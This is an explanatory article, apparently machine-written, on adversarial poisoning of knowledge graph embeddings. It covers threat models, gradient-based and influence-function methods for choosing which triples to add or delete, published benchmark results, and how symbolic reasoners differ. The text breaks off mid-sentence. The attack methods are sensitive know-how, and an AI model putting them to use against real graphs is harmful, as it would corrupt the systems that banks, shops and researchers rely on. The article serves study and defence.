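# Adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embeddings and triples, and how they differ from attacks on symbolic reasoning pipelines

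## What are knowledge graphs, embeddings and symbolic reasoners, and what counts as an attack?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which each fact joins two things by a named relation. Search engines, online shops, banks and biomedical researchers use such graphs to combine information from many sources, and run programs that infer new facts from the stored ones. An adversarial attack on a knowledge graph is a deliberate change, often to very few facts, that makes these programs give wrong answers. The effect of a change depends on the kind of program. Some programs learn numerical vectors from the facts and use them to estimate which missing facts are likely. Others apply explicit logical rules or queries directly to the stored facts.

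The definition of a knowledge graph is contested. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it inclusively as a graph of data meant to "accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Some graphs, such as Wikidata and DBpedia, are open to everyone online, while companies such as Google, Amazon and Bloomberg keep others for their own use. The basic unit of both kinds is the triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity).

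A graph of two triples is enough to show most of what follows:

- (Ana, bornIn, Lyon)
- (Lyon, locatedIn, France)

One rule accompanies it:

bornIn(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y) → bornIn(X, Y)

In words, anyone born in a place was also born in any larger place that contains it. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule as its example of a sound rule.

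The triple (Ana, bornIn, France) is true, but the graph does not contain it. What a missing triple means depends on the convention. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Automatically extracted graphs are so incomplete that filling in missing triples has become a task in its own right, and there are two quite different ways to fill in this one.

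### Deriving the missing fact

The rule above is a Horn rule, in which a conjunction of conditions (the body) implies a single conclusion (the head). A program applies the rule by grounding it, which means searching for entities to replace the variables so that every condition in the body matches a triple in the graph. With X = Ana, Z = Lyon and Y = France, both conditions match, and (Ana, bornIn, France) follows. The two triples and the rule together form a derivation, a set of triples and rules that suffices to prove the conclusion without estimating how plausible it is.

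Hogan and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In materialisation, the program applies the rules repeatedly, adding each conclusion to the graph, until it reaches a fixpoint, where the rules produce nothing new. If the graph also held (France, locatedIn, Europe), a first pass would add (Ana, bornIn, France) and a second would use that new triple to add (Ana, bornIn, Europe). In query rewriting, the program extends the query and leaves the graph unchanged. For a query about where Ana was born, it looks for her recorded birthplace and every place that contains it.

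### Scoring the missing fact

A knowledge graph embedding reaches the same triple without using a rule. It assigns a vector, a list of numbers, to every entity and relation, and a scoring function turns a triple's three vectors into one number for how plausible the triple is.

The best-known scoring function belongs to TransE, a model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013. TransE treats a relation as a step through space. If a triple holds, then the head vector plus the relation vector should land near the tail vector:

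score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The bars denote length, so the best possible score is zero. Take invented vectors of two numbers each: Ana (0.1, 0.2), bornIn (0.5, 0.3), Lyon (0.6, 0.4), France (0.7, 0.5) and Japan (−0.4, 0.5). Ana plus bornIn gives (0.6, 0.5). That point lies 0.1 from Lyon, 0.1 from France and 1.0 from Japan, so (Ana, bornIn, France) scores −0.1 and (Ana, bornIn, Japan) scores −1.0. (Real vectors are longer, with 20 or 50 numbers in the original experiments, and Bordes and colleagues also rescale every entity vector to length one, which these figures ignore.)

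The example also shows a weakness of TransE. For Lyon and France both to score exactly zero as Ana's birthplace, their vectors would have to be identical, and locatedIn would have to be the zero vector. TransE can only approximate a relation unless each head has one tail and each tail has one head.

DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the product of the three vectors position by position and sums the results:

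score(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ

With Ana (1, 2), bornIn (0.5, 1) and France (2, 1), the score is 1 · 0.5 · 2 + 2 · 1 · 1 = 3. Japan at (2, −1) would get 1 − 2 = −1. Here a higher score means a more plausible triple, and there is no upper limit. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, (France, bornIn, Ana) also scores 3, so DistMult cannot distinguish a relation from its inverse. Still, when Yang and colleagues tested it on FB15k, an extract of the general-purpose graph Freebase, it placed the correct entity among its top ten answers in 57.7% of cases, against 53.9% for their version of TransE. Two later models are common in attack experiments. ComplEx uses complex numbers so that the order of the entities matters, and ConvE passes the head and relation vectors through a convolutional layer, a component often used in image recognition.

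The vectors start out random. Training needs examples of false triples as well as true ones, but a knowledge graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true. Bordes and colleagues therefore manufacture the false ones: they take a stored triple and replace its head or its tail, though never both, with a random entity. From (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) the procedure might produce (Ana, bornIn, Japan). For each such pair it computes a penalty,

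max(0, γ + d(true) − d(corrupted))

where d is the distance ‖h + r − t‖ and γ is a margin fixed in advance. With γ = 1 and the TransE vectors above, the penalty for this pair is 1 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. It reaches zero once the corrupted triple lies at least one full unit further off than the true one. Training adjusts the vectors in many small steps to shrink the total.

The procedure consults no rule, and the random replacement can just as well produce (Ana, bornIn, France). The graph does not contain that triple, so training would treat it as false, and because France lies so close, the penalty would be ten times larger, at 1.0. Training on a graph of two triples therefore gives no basis for scoring France highly. A high score has to come from other triples in a larger graph, such as those recording both a city and a country of birth for thousands of other people. Bhardwaj (2022), in *Adversarial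 Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, calls such regularities relation inference patterns and stresses that the learning algorithm does not encode them explicitly. The learned representations can still capture them. Yang and colleagues recovered rules such as "born in a city, and the city is in a country, implies nationality" by combining the learned relation representations and comparing the result with those of other relations.

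### Measuring link prediction

The standard test of an embedding is link prediction. Researchers hold back some true triples, train the model on the rest, and then use it to fill gaps such as (Ana, bornIn, ?). The model scores every entity in the graph as a candidate, and the result is the rank of the correct one. Each test triple yields two ranks, one for its missing tail and one for its missing head. Some gaps have several true answers. If the held-back triple is (Ana, bornIn, France) but (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) is also true, ranking Lyon above France is not a mistake, so the usual "filtered" protocol removes all other known answers before computing the rank.

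Two summary figures dominate the literature. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank. Hits@10 is the share of correct answers in the top ten. Suppose three questions put the correct answer at ranks 1, 4 and 20:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 ≈ 0.43

Hits@10 = 2/3 ≈ 67%

An attack can affect the two measures differently. If the answer at rank 1 drops to rank 2, MRR falls to 0.27 while Hits@10 stays the same. If the answer at rank 4 drops to rank 12, MRR falls only to 0.38, but Hits@10 falls by half, to 33%. Moving the answer at rank 20 down to rank 2,000 would barely change either measure. A drop in MRR therefore mostly reflects damage to answers that the model had ranked first or close to first.

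Most attack experiments use two benchmark graphs. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase and, in the version Bhardwaj used, has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training triples. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and is much sparser, with 40,559 entities, 11 relations and 86,835 training triples. Both replaced older extracts in which a model could get many test answers directly from an inverse relation in the training data.

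### Exact reasoners and rule learners

Two kinds of program apply rules like the one about birthplaces, and later comparisons depend on keeping them apart.

An exact reasoner takes facts and rules from outside and returns what follows from them. The clearest examples are engines for Datalog, a language of Horn-style rules. *Optimised Storage for Datalog Reasoning* (2023) lists RDFox, VLog and Vadalog among the systems that materialise all conclusions before answering queries. Ontology reasoners work similarly with statements about classes, such as "every city is a place". Engines for SPARQL, the standard query language for graph data on the web, also belong here because they return whatever matches the query.

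Symbolic reasoning is not always exact. Hogan and colleagues point out that for a sufficiently rich ontology language, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. Practical reasoners therefore either restrict the language or miss some conclusions. Plain Horn rules over a finite graph avoid this problem because they can add only finitely many triples, so materialisation must end.

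A rule learner, by contrast, derives weighted rules from the triples and uses them to predict missing triples. Hogan and colleagues define a rule's support as the number of its conclusions that the graph confirms, and its confidence as the share confirmed. If the birthplace rule yielded a country for 100 people and the graph already recorded that country for 90 of them, its support would be 90 and its confidence 0.9. In their own example, 187 of 195 capital cities have international airports, so a learner would predict one for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, which has none.

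The confidence also depends on what the learner counts as a counterexample. AMIE, an influential rule-mining program, treats an absent triple as false if the graph records some other value for the same entity and relation. Ana therefore counts against the birthplace rule, because the graph records a birthplace for her other than France. The embedding's corrupted triples carry the same risk of treating a true but absent triple as false. Both methods learn from absent triples, whereas an exact reasoner with plain Horn rules draws conclusions only from triples that are present.

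The two activities are usually called deduction and induction. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024) illustrates deduction with an employee who must work in New York because their company is there, and induction with a generalisation about staff turnover among New York companies. Deleting a triple from an exact reasoner's graph may remove conclusions but leaves the rules unchanged, whereas the same deletion can change the rules that a rule learner produces. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, deleting the triple that places the actor Zoe Saldana's birth in the USA may prevent a learner from finding the birthplace rule, and adding a false triple about James Cameron's birth may lead it to learn a rule that people are born in the country where they studied.

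The field's terminology blurs this distinction. Zhao and colleagues count a rule learner, NCRL, among the "embedding methods" they attack, alongside TransE and models built on graph neural networks (which compute each entity's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors). Results about "rule-based methods" in such a study concern learned rules and cannot be assumed to hold for a Datalog engine.

### The threat model

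Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. Here, it covers the attacker's goal, access, actions and timing.

An attack may be targeted or untargeted. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), the first study of such attacks on embeddings, defines a targeted attack as one that lowers or raises the plausibility of a chosen fact outside the training set. For example, an attacker might want (Ana, bornIn, France) to rank lower or (Ana, bornIn, Japan) to rank higher. An untargeted attack aims to reduce performance across all test triples, which the attacker does not know. Zhao and colleagues consider this case more realistic, since someone who tampers with a recommendation system's graph can hardly know in advance which recommendations the system will have to make. This holds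 for recommendations but less so for fraud, the case Bhardwaj has in mind, because a money launderer knows which link between two people to hide from the bank.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the system. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, including all the vectors. Bhardwaj assumes this level of access, on the principle that a system's security should not depend on secrecy, and so measures something close to the worst case. A weaker attacker can only submit triples and read their scores. An even weaker one can see only the graph, and may train a surrogate for the victim's model on it. The label "black-box" covers both of these weaker attackers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, use it for attacks that don't require the victim model's gradients (the quantities that show how its output responds to small changes), while Zhao and colleagues assume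 an attacker with no access to the model or the test triples.

An attacker can add a triple, delete one, or replace one, which is a deletion plus an addition. A perturbation budget limits the number of changes. Zhang and colleagues set this limit per targeted fact, while Zhao and colleagues set it for the whole graph. Li and colleagues allow one addition or deletion per target, and they target only test triples that all four of their victim models rank first. Their results therefore show how far answers fall from a perfect rank, where MRR is most sensitive, as the arithmetic above shows. Additions also give the attacker more candidates to search than deletions, which are limited to existing triples. On FB15k-237, a given head entity could combine with any of 237 relations and 14,505 tails, which makes about 3.4 million possible triples.

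Poisoning changes the data before training, while evasion changes the input at query time. An attacker who works through the graph can only poison the embeddings described here. After training, the model computes scores from its vectors and does not use the triples again, so, as Bhardwaj notes, later edits to the graph do not change its predictions. An exact reasoner has no separate training phase. If someone adds (Ben, bornIn, Lyon), the reasoner will conclude that Ben was born in France when it is next queried, or as soon as it has updated its materialised conclusions. The embedding has no vector for Ben and cannot score any triple about him until somebody retrains it.

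### Triples, vectors and rules as separate targets

Accounts of "attacks on knowledge graphs" often fail to distinguish three things an attacker might alter: the stored triples, the vectors learned from them, and the rules or queries that a program applies to them. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, draw part of this distinction for embeddings by altering the graph, the learned parameters and the training labels (which mark the triples that count as true during training) in separate experiments. They don't test attacks on rules, because the models they study have none.

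The example graph shows how much the consequences differ. The table assumes an embedding and a rule learner already trained on a larger graph containing Ana and Lyon.

| The attacker's change | Trained embedding | Exact reasoner | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes (Lyon, locatedIn, France) | Nothing changes until retraining; afterwards many scores may shift | (Ana, bornIn, France) disappears if it has no other derivation | The prediction for Ana disappears in the same way; the rule's weight may change at the next round of learning |
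| Moves the vector for France | The score of every triple that involves France changes at once | No effect | No effect, if it predicts from rules alone |
| Rewrites the rule's conclusion as citizenOf(X, Y) | No effect | (Ana, bornIn, France) disappears and (Ana, citizenOf, France) takes its place | The same, until it learns its rules afresh |

Attacks in the top row require only the ability to edit the graph, and some open graphs let anyone do this. Attacks in the middle row require breaking into the system where the model is stored, and those in the bottom row require write access to the rules. This difference in access is one reason most of the research concerns triples.

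A deployed reasoner usually gets its facts from another component, such as a program that extracts them from text, and its rules and queries from people or other programs. Together these form a symbolic reasoning pipeline, and an attacker can interfere at any of these points without changing the reasoner. Given the false triple (Lyon, locatedIn, Japan), the reasoner will derive that Ana was born in Japan, and every step of that derivation will be valid.

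## How can a few changed triples move an embedding?

Edited triples affect an embedding only when it is next trained, which makes it hard for the attacker to choose edits that will produce the wrong vectors.

### The two-level problem

Written out, the attacker's task contains one optimisation inside another:

choose G′ to maximise L_attack(Z, θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, G′)

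G′ is the changed graph, which may differ from the original only within the perturbation budget. θ is the set of all the model's vectors, and Z is the set of target triples. The inner problem is ordinary training on the changed graph, and the outer problem measures how badly the resulting model scores the targets. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) posed the problem in this form for graphs with a single kind of edge, and Bhardwaj uses the same form for knowledge graphs.

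Finding the most harmful change by trying every permitted one and retraining the model each time would take too much computation. In YAGO3-10, a benchmark graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, about 4.5 million possible additions share a given target's tail. An attacker allowed two additions would have roughly ten trillion pairs to test, and each test means training on more than a million triples. There are far fewer candidate deletions, but each one still requires a full training run.

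Researchers who poison image classifiers can treat the data as continuous numbers and trace the gradient of the outer loss back through the training steps. Bhardwaj gives two reasons why this does not work for knowledge graph embeddings. First, an embedding model looks up each entity's vector in a table, so there is no differentiable function from the graph to the vectors. Second, a continuous version of the graph would need one number for every possible triple, or about 50 billion for FB15k-237. The attacks described below therefore replace the inner training run with an estimate, computed mostly from a model already trained on the clean graph.

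### How far one triple can move an entity

TransE is simple enough to show by hand what such an estimate has to capture. Suppose that training minimises the squared distance ‖h + r − t‖², and that every vector is fixed except that of one head entity, h. Each of its triples (h, rᵢ, tᵢ) fits perfectly when h = tᵢ − rᵢ. Setting the derivative of the total to zero, Σ 2(h + rᵢ − tᵢ) = 0, gives the compromise between them:

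h = the mean of (tᵢ − rᵢ) over all the entity's triples

Now let n true triples agree on one point, and let the attacker add m false ones that agree on another point 2 units away. The entity moves by

2m / (n + m)

With one true triple and one false one, the entity moves 1.0. With nine true triples, one false triple moves it only 0.2, and the attacker would need nine false triples to move it 1.0. Each additional false triple also has less effect. Against a single true triple, a second false one brings the total movement to 1.33, and a third brings it to 1.5.

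The effect of a deletion depends heavily on which triple is deleted. Suppose an entity's embedding is the average of the points implied by its ten triples, and nine of them imply the same point while the tenth implies a point 2 units away. The embedding then sits 0.2 from the point the nine share. Deleting the tenth triple moves it by 0.2, whereas deleting one of the nine moves it by about 0.02.

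The invented vectors for Ana show how such a shift can change an answer. If (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) is her only triple, her vector settles at Lyon − bornIn = (0.1, 0.1). The point Ana + bornIn is 0.14 from France and 1.0 from Japan. The attacker adds (Ana, citizenOf, Japan), and for simplicity citizenOf has the same vector as bornIn. This triple would fit perfectly if Ana's vector were (−0.9, 0.2), so her vector moves halfway there, to (−0.4, 0.15). France is now 0.60 away and Japan 0.50, so the model ranks Japan above France as her birthplace, although the attacker added nothing about her birth. If Ana had started with nine triples that all fit perfectly at (0.1, 0.1), the same addition would have put France at 0.22 and Japan at 0.90.

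The false citizenship triple affects the model's answer about Ana's birth because the model has only one vector for Ana. The birthplace rule would still give France, since none of its conditions mentions citizenship.

Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. The other vectors move too, so Japan and citizenOf would shift partway towards Ana. Corrupted triples push entities away from wrong answers, and a true triple that already beats its corrupted partner by the margin has no effect. The vectors start out random, so two runs on the same graph give different results. The calculation also squares the distance, which exaggerates the effect of outliers. With plain distance, the entity would stay at the point favoured by the majority until there were as many false triples as true ones. Multiplicative models such as DistMult do not average in this way. But entities with few triples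 are still easier to move, as the calculation suggests and the experiments below confirm.

### Following the gradient

Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure for moving an entity's embedding. They chose entities over relations because a relation appears in far more triples, which makes n in the calculation above very large. Freebase, for example, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types.

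The procedure begins with the direction in which the entity should move. To lower the score f of a target triple with head h, the attacker wants the shift

ε* = −ε_h · ∂f/∂h

where the derivative gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and ε_h sets the size of the step. Take the target (Ana, bornIn, France), with Ana at her original position of (0.1, 0.2). Ana + bornIn falls 0.1 to the left of France, so the quickest way to lower the score is to push Ana further left. With a step of 0.5, the desired position is (−0.4, 0.2).

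Next, each possible edit receives a benefit score. For deleting an existing triple (h, r, t) of the same head entity, it is

η⁻ = f(h, r, t) − λ₁ · f(h + ε*, r, t)

and for adding a new one,

η⁺ = λ₂ · f(h + ε*, r, t) − λ₃ · f(h, r, t)

The attacker sets the weights λ. The deletion score is high for a triple that fits the entity's present position but not the desired one, since such a triple holds the entity in place. With all weights at 1, (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) gets −0.10 + 0.51 = 0.41. The addition score is high for a triple that fits the desired position better than the present one. For example, (Ana, citizenOf, Japan) would go from −1.0 to −0.5, a benefit of 0.5. The attacker then makes the M highest-scoring edits, where M is the budget per target.

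An attacker can choose the edits without retraining the model. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, Zhang and colleagues chose deletions in 0.13 seconds per target and additions in 3.36 seconds, though they scored only a random sample of the candidate additions.

A direct attack like this leaves traces next to the target, so somebody checking the triples about Ana might find them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also designed an indirect attack, which edits the triples of a proxy entity several links away and relies on training to pass the effect to the target. Working outwards from the target, the attacker looks for a shift in its neighbour that would make the link between the two fit the target's desired position better than its present one. The attacker then repeats the calculation for the neighbour's neighbour, and so on until it reaches the proxy. Finally, it subtracts a penalty from the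 benefit score of an edit at the proxy. The penalty grows with the number of triples attached to the entities along the path, because an entity with many triples hardly moves when one neighbour does.

To test the attacks, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 target triples at random from the test sets of FB15k and WN18, the predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR. They attacked TransE, its variant TransR, which projects entities into a separate space for each relation, and RESCAL, a multiplicative model that uses a whole matrix for each relation. The table shows the targets' MRR, with the number of edits per target in brackets.

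| Graph and model | Clean | Direct deletion | Direct addition | Indirect deletion | Indirect addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.19 (4) | 0.24 (8) | 0.22 (20) | 0.23 (60) |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.18 (4) | 0.21 (8) | 0.21 (20) | 0.22 (60) |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.13 (4) | 0.17 (8) | 0.16 (20) | 0.17 (60) |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.11 (1) | 0.21 (6) | 0.35 (5) | 0.32 (20) |
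| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.11 (1) | 0.22 (6) | 0.41 (5) | 0.34 (20) |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.02 (1) | 0.30 (6) | 0.38 (5) | 0.39 (20) |

Direct deletion was strikingly effective on WN18, where deleting a single triple per target cut RESCAL's Hits@10 from 72% to 5%, while deleting a random triple left it at 67%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to the number of triples per entity, which is much lower in WN18. Inverse triples in the older extracts may also have contributed, since deleting one can remove most of the evidence for a test answer.

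The other results are weaker than they look. On FB15k, eight chosen additions per target lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24, and so did eight random ones, although the chosen additions lowered Hits@10 further (to 42%, against 46%). Some random edits even raised the scores: random indirect deletions on WN18 raised TransE's score from 0.39 to 0.44. If random edits can change the score by 0.05, there is little evidence that the indirect attack works, because ten of its twelve results lie within 0.05 of the clean score. Zhang and colleagues also tested only proxies one link away, whereas the argument that indirect attacks are hard to detect concerns longer paths, where the number of triples to check grows exponentially.

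### Estimating the change in a score

The benefit scores rank the possible edits but don't predict how much the target's score will change after training. In the same year, *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced a method that does predict this change, called CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits).

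CRIAGE applies to models that score a triple as z · t, where t is the tail vector and z is a vector computed from the head and the relation. DistMult computes z by multiplying the head and relation vectors element by element, and ConvE by passing them through its convolutional layer. The attacker can add or delete only triples with the same tail as the target, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that each edit changes only the tail's vector. The change in the target's score is then the dot product of z and the change in t.

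What remains is to find the change in t without retraining. At the end of training the loss is at a minimum, so its slope with respect to t is zero. A new triple makes the slope non-zero, and t has to move until it is zero again. Pezeshkpour and colleagues approximate the slope by a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion) and solve for the distance:

change in t = (1 − φ) · (H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

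Here z′ is the vector for the new triple's head and relation, and φ is the probability that the model already assigns to that triple. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to t, and measures how strongly the existing triples hold the tail in place. Adding the triple moves the tail little if φ is near 1 or H is large.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with z = 1, z′ = −1 and φ = 0.1. If H is 0.5, the target's score falls by 0.9/0.59, or about 1.5, compared with only about 0.18 if H is 5. A larger number of true triples, n, had the same effect in the TransE calculation.

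Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate on Nations, with 14 entities, and Kinship, with 104, because these graphs are small enough to retrain on repeatedly. They removed a target's neighbouring triples one at a time, retraining after each removal, and ranked the triples by the true change in the target's score. They then compared this ranking with the one from CRIAGE, and made a similar comparison for additions. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. Ranking the triples by the model's own scores gave correlations near zero, so a model's confidence in a triple is a poor guide to how much that triple affects a given prediction.

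For deletions, the attacker can apply the formula to every triple that shares the target's tail. There are too many possible additions to check each one, so CRIAGE treats z′ as if it could be any vector and searches for the most damaging one. A second neural network, the inverter, then converts that vector into an actual head and relation. On test pairs, the inverter recovered both in 89.5% to 98.0% of cases.

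Adding one false triple per test triple of YAGO3-10, chosen to demote the true answer, lowered DistMult's Hits@1 (the share of correct answers ranked first) from 37.0% to 29.1%. Adding a random triple lowered it only to 34.9%. A variant that instead promotes the false answer ranked just behind the true one lowered it to 27.7%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that a false triple is easier to promote than a true one is to demote, because no existing triples support the false triple's current score. Using the better variant for each target lowered Hits@1 to 26.9% for DistMult, and from 41.2% to 31.9% for ConvE.

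The paper's introduction cites much larger losses, up to 50.7 points on YAGO3-10 and 27.3 on WN18. These come from the 100 test triples per graph that the model predicted correctly by the narrowest margin. Those predictions were already fragile, and on YAGO3-10 even a random addition lowered DistMult's score on them by 12.4 points. Across all test triples, the largest losses were 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18.

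The method is narrow in scope. Its formula assumes the model is trained with binary cross-entropy loss, which treats every triple as a yes-or-no question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues sketch an extension to additive models such as TransE, but their attack experiments cover only DistMult and ConvE.

### Deleting the most influential triple

Researchers who try to explain neural networks had already developed general tools for finding the training examples that most influenced a given prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) applied three kinds of these tools to embeddings, deleted the triples they identified, and compared the results.

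An attacker using instance similarity deletes the neighbouring triple most similar to the target, comparing triples as the model represents them. DistMult represents a triple as the element-by-element product of its three vectors, which it then sums to get the score. In the earlier example, (Ana, bornIn, France) has the vectors (1, 2), (0.5, 1) and (2, 1), so its product is (1, 2) and its score is 3. Another of Ana's triples with the product (1.5, 2) would point in almost the same direction (cosine 0.98), while one with the product (2, −1) would be at right angles to it (cosine 0).

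Gradient similarity compares how training on each of two triples would change the model's parameters. If a training step on the neighbour would move the parameters in the same direction as a step on the target, the neighbour has probably raised the target's score.

The third tool, the influence function, adds the resistance of the rest of the training data:

influence of x on z = g(z) · H⁻¹ g(x)

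where g is the gradient of the loss for a triple, z is now the target triple and x the candidate for deletion. H is again a Hessian, but for all the model's parameters at once, whereas CRIAGE computes it for a single tail. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried the influence function, they ran out of memory with vectors of more than ten numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by estimating its effect on each target's gradient from samples of the training data, which takes about as long as one pass through the training set per target.

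None of these tools can rank triples that are not in the graph, so to add one, Bhardwaj and colleagues take the most influential existing triple and replace one of its entities with the entity whose vector is least similar to the original's. If that triple were (Ana, bornIn, Lyon), the attacker would add a second birthplace for Ana, with a vector as unlike Lyon's as possible.

In the experiments, a white-box attacker makes one edit per target, among the triples that share an entity with it. The targets are up to 100 test triples that the victim model ranked first, so their MRR before the attack is 1.00. The table shows the MRR after deletions for two of the four models. Random deletions marked "anywhere" can fall outside the target's neighbourhood.

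| How the attacker chooses the deletion | DistMult, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| At random, next to the target | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Direct deletion (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | failed | 0.62 | failed |
| Instance similarity (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
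| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

CRIAGE failed on ConvE because the Hessian had no inverse.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report improving "MRR degradation" by up to 62% over the baselines, but they do not show how they calculated the figure. The closest match is DistMult on WN18RR, where the best attack lowered MRR by 75% and deleting a random neighbouring triple lowered it by 13%, a difference of 62 percentage points. This reading is not certain, because the same subtraction for ConvE would give 65. If it is correct, the figure measures the advantage over a random edit. The advantage over CRIAGE, the strongest earlier attack on DistMult, is 48 points. An answer that drops from first place to fourth loses 75% of its reciprocal rank, so a 75% fall in MRR does not mean that the model lost 75% of its answers.

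The results on FB15k-237 need a different correction. Deleting one arbitrary triple per target, about 100 out of 272,115, reduced DistMult's MRR to 0.68. So few unrelated deletions are too few to be a likely cause. The drop probably occurred because the targets were chosen for ranking first in one training run, and a second run will rank some of them lower even without an attack. Measured from 0.68, the best deletion attack lowered DistMult's MRR by about 0.12, rather than the 0.44 that the table seems to show.

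Individual cases show why the two graphs differ. In WN18RR, one target triple links "departed" to "snuff it" as a derivationally related form. The most influential triple is the same one with the two entities swapped. Deleting such triples moved the worst-affected answers from first place almost to the bottom of a list of about 40,000 entities. On FB15k-237, the largest fall that Bhardwaj reports for ComplEx is about 150 places. In one target triple there, J. K. Rowling is credited with the story of the film *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, and the attack deleted the equivalent triple for *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The rank did not change, because the two films share a cast, genres and award nominations, and the remaining triples were enough to support the answer.

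The fast methods did about as well as the slow one, except against ConvE on WN18RR, where instance similarity did no better than chance. Choosing deletions for 100 DistMult targets on WN18RR took 0.07 seconds with cosine similarity, under 10 seconds with gradient similarity and 4,752 seconds with the influence function. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest the ConvE result arises because the model's representation of a triple comes from deeper layers of the network. TransE on WN18RR is hard to judge because it ranked only 15 test triples first. Zhang and colleagues' direct deletion was slightly the best attack there, with an MRR of 0.54 against 0.56 for cosine similarity.

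Additions achieved much less. On WN18RR, the best ones lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE only to between 0.86 and 0.89, and on TransE no method did better than a random neighbouring addition. Many of the TransE targets involved hierarchies, such as part-whole relations. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that deleting a link breaks the hierarchy, while adding a link of the same kind leaves it in place.

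### What later attacks changed

Later work follows the pattern these methods set of estimating each triple's influence on a target, editing the most promising one, retraining the model and measuring the effect. The biggest change since then is that later attacks don't need to read the victim's vectors, as all those above do. Li and colleagues compared both kinds in 2025, again with one edit per target. On WN18RR, deletions chosen by the influence function reduced DistMult's MRR to 0.30. Deletions based on rules mined from the graph by AnyBURL, a rule learner, reduced it to 0.29, as did those of PLM-Attack, which uses a pretrained language model. Li and colleagues' own attack, which gives a large language model a shortlist of triples as a multiple-choice question, reduced it to 0.21.

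In one of their examples, the target triple links "feverish" to "pyrexia", and the language model picks the reverse triple for deletion, giving as its reason that the two support each other. When the decisive evidence is this easy to see in the graph, an attacker gains little from reading the vectors, so keeping the embedding model's parameters secret would give its owner little protection.

The comparison also shows that an attack's measured effect depends heavily on the implementation. For ConvE on WN18RR, Li and colleagues found the influence function no better than random deletion, with an MRR of 0.86 for both. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported an MRR of 0.22 for the influence function. The two teams trained their victim models separately and chose different targets.

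Other limits have barely changed. On FB15k-237, no deletion method in the comparison brought DistMult below 0.57, compared with 0.66 for random deletion. Additions to WN18RR still left every model at 0.81 or higher. Because additions were weak, Bhardwaj chose them using patterns such as symmetry, which the next section describes.

Later researchers have also changed the attacker's aims. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, describes a black-box attack designed to stay hidden by preserving the model's performance on clean triples. Zhao and colleagues' attack is untargeted. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) treats Zhang and colleagues' deletion score as a way to explain predictions, taking the triples whose removal would most weaken a prediction as the reasons for it.

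## How do attackers use patterns in the graph to choose triples?

Gradient and influence methods use the victim model's embeddings to find the triples that most affect its prediction for a target triple. In WN18RR, the triple they find is often the target with its two entities swapped. Attackers can also start by looking for such patterns, and some of these attacks need only the graph.

### Symmetry, inversion and composition

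Three patterns matter most, and all of them are Horn rules. Under symmetry, a relation holds in both directions:

- If (Ana, marriedTo, Ben),
- then (Ben, marriedTo, Ana).

Under inversion, one relation reverses another:

- If (Ana, citizenOf, France),
- then (France, hasCitizen, Ana).

Under composition, two relations in sequence imply a third:

- If (Ana, bornIn, Lyon) and (Lyon, locatedIn, France),
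- then (Ana, citizenOf, France).

TransE shows why an embedding that has learned such a pattern also gives its consequences a high score. Suppose that training on many citizens has made hasCitizen the exact opposite of citizenOf, so that the two vectors add up to zero. Then for any new citizen, such as Cara,

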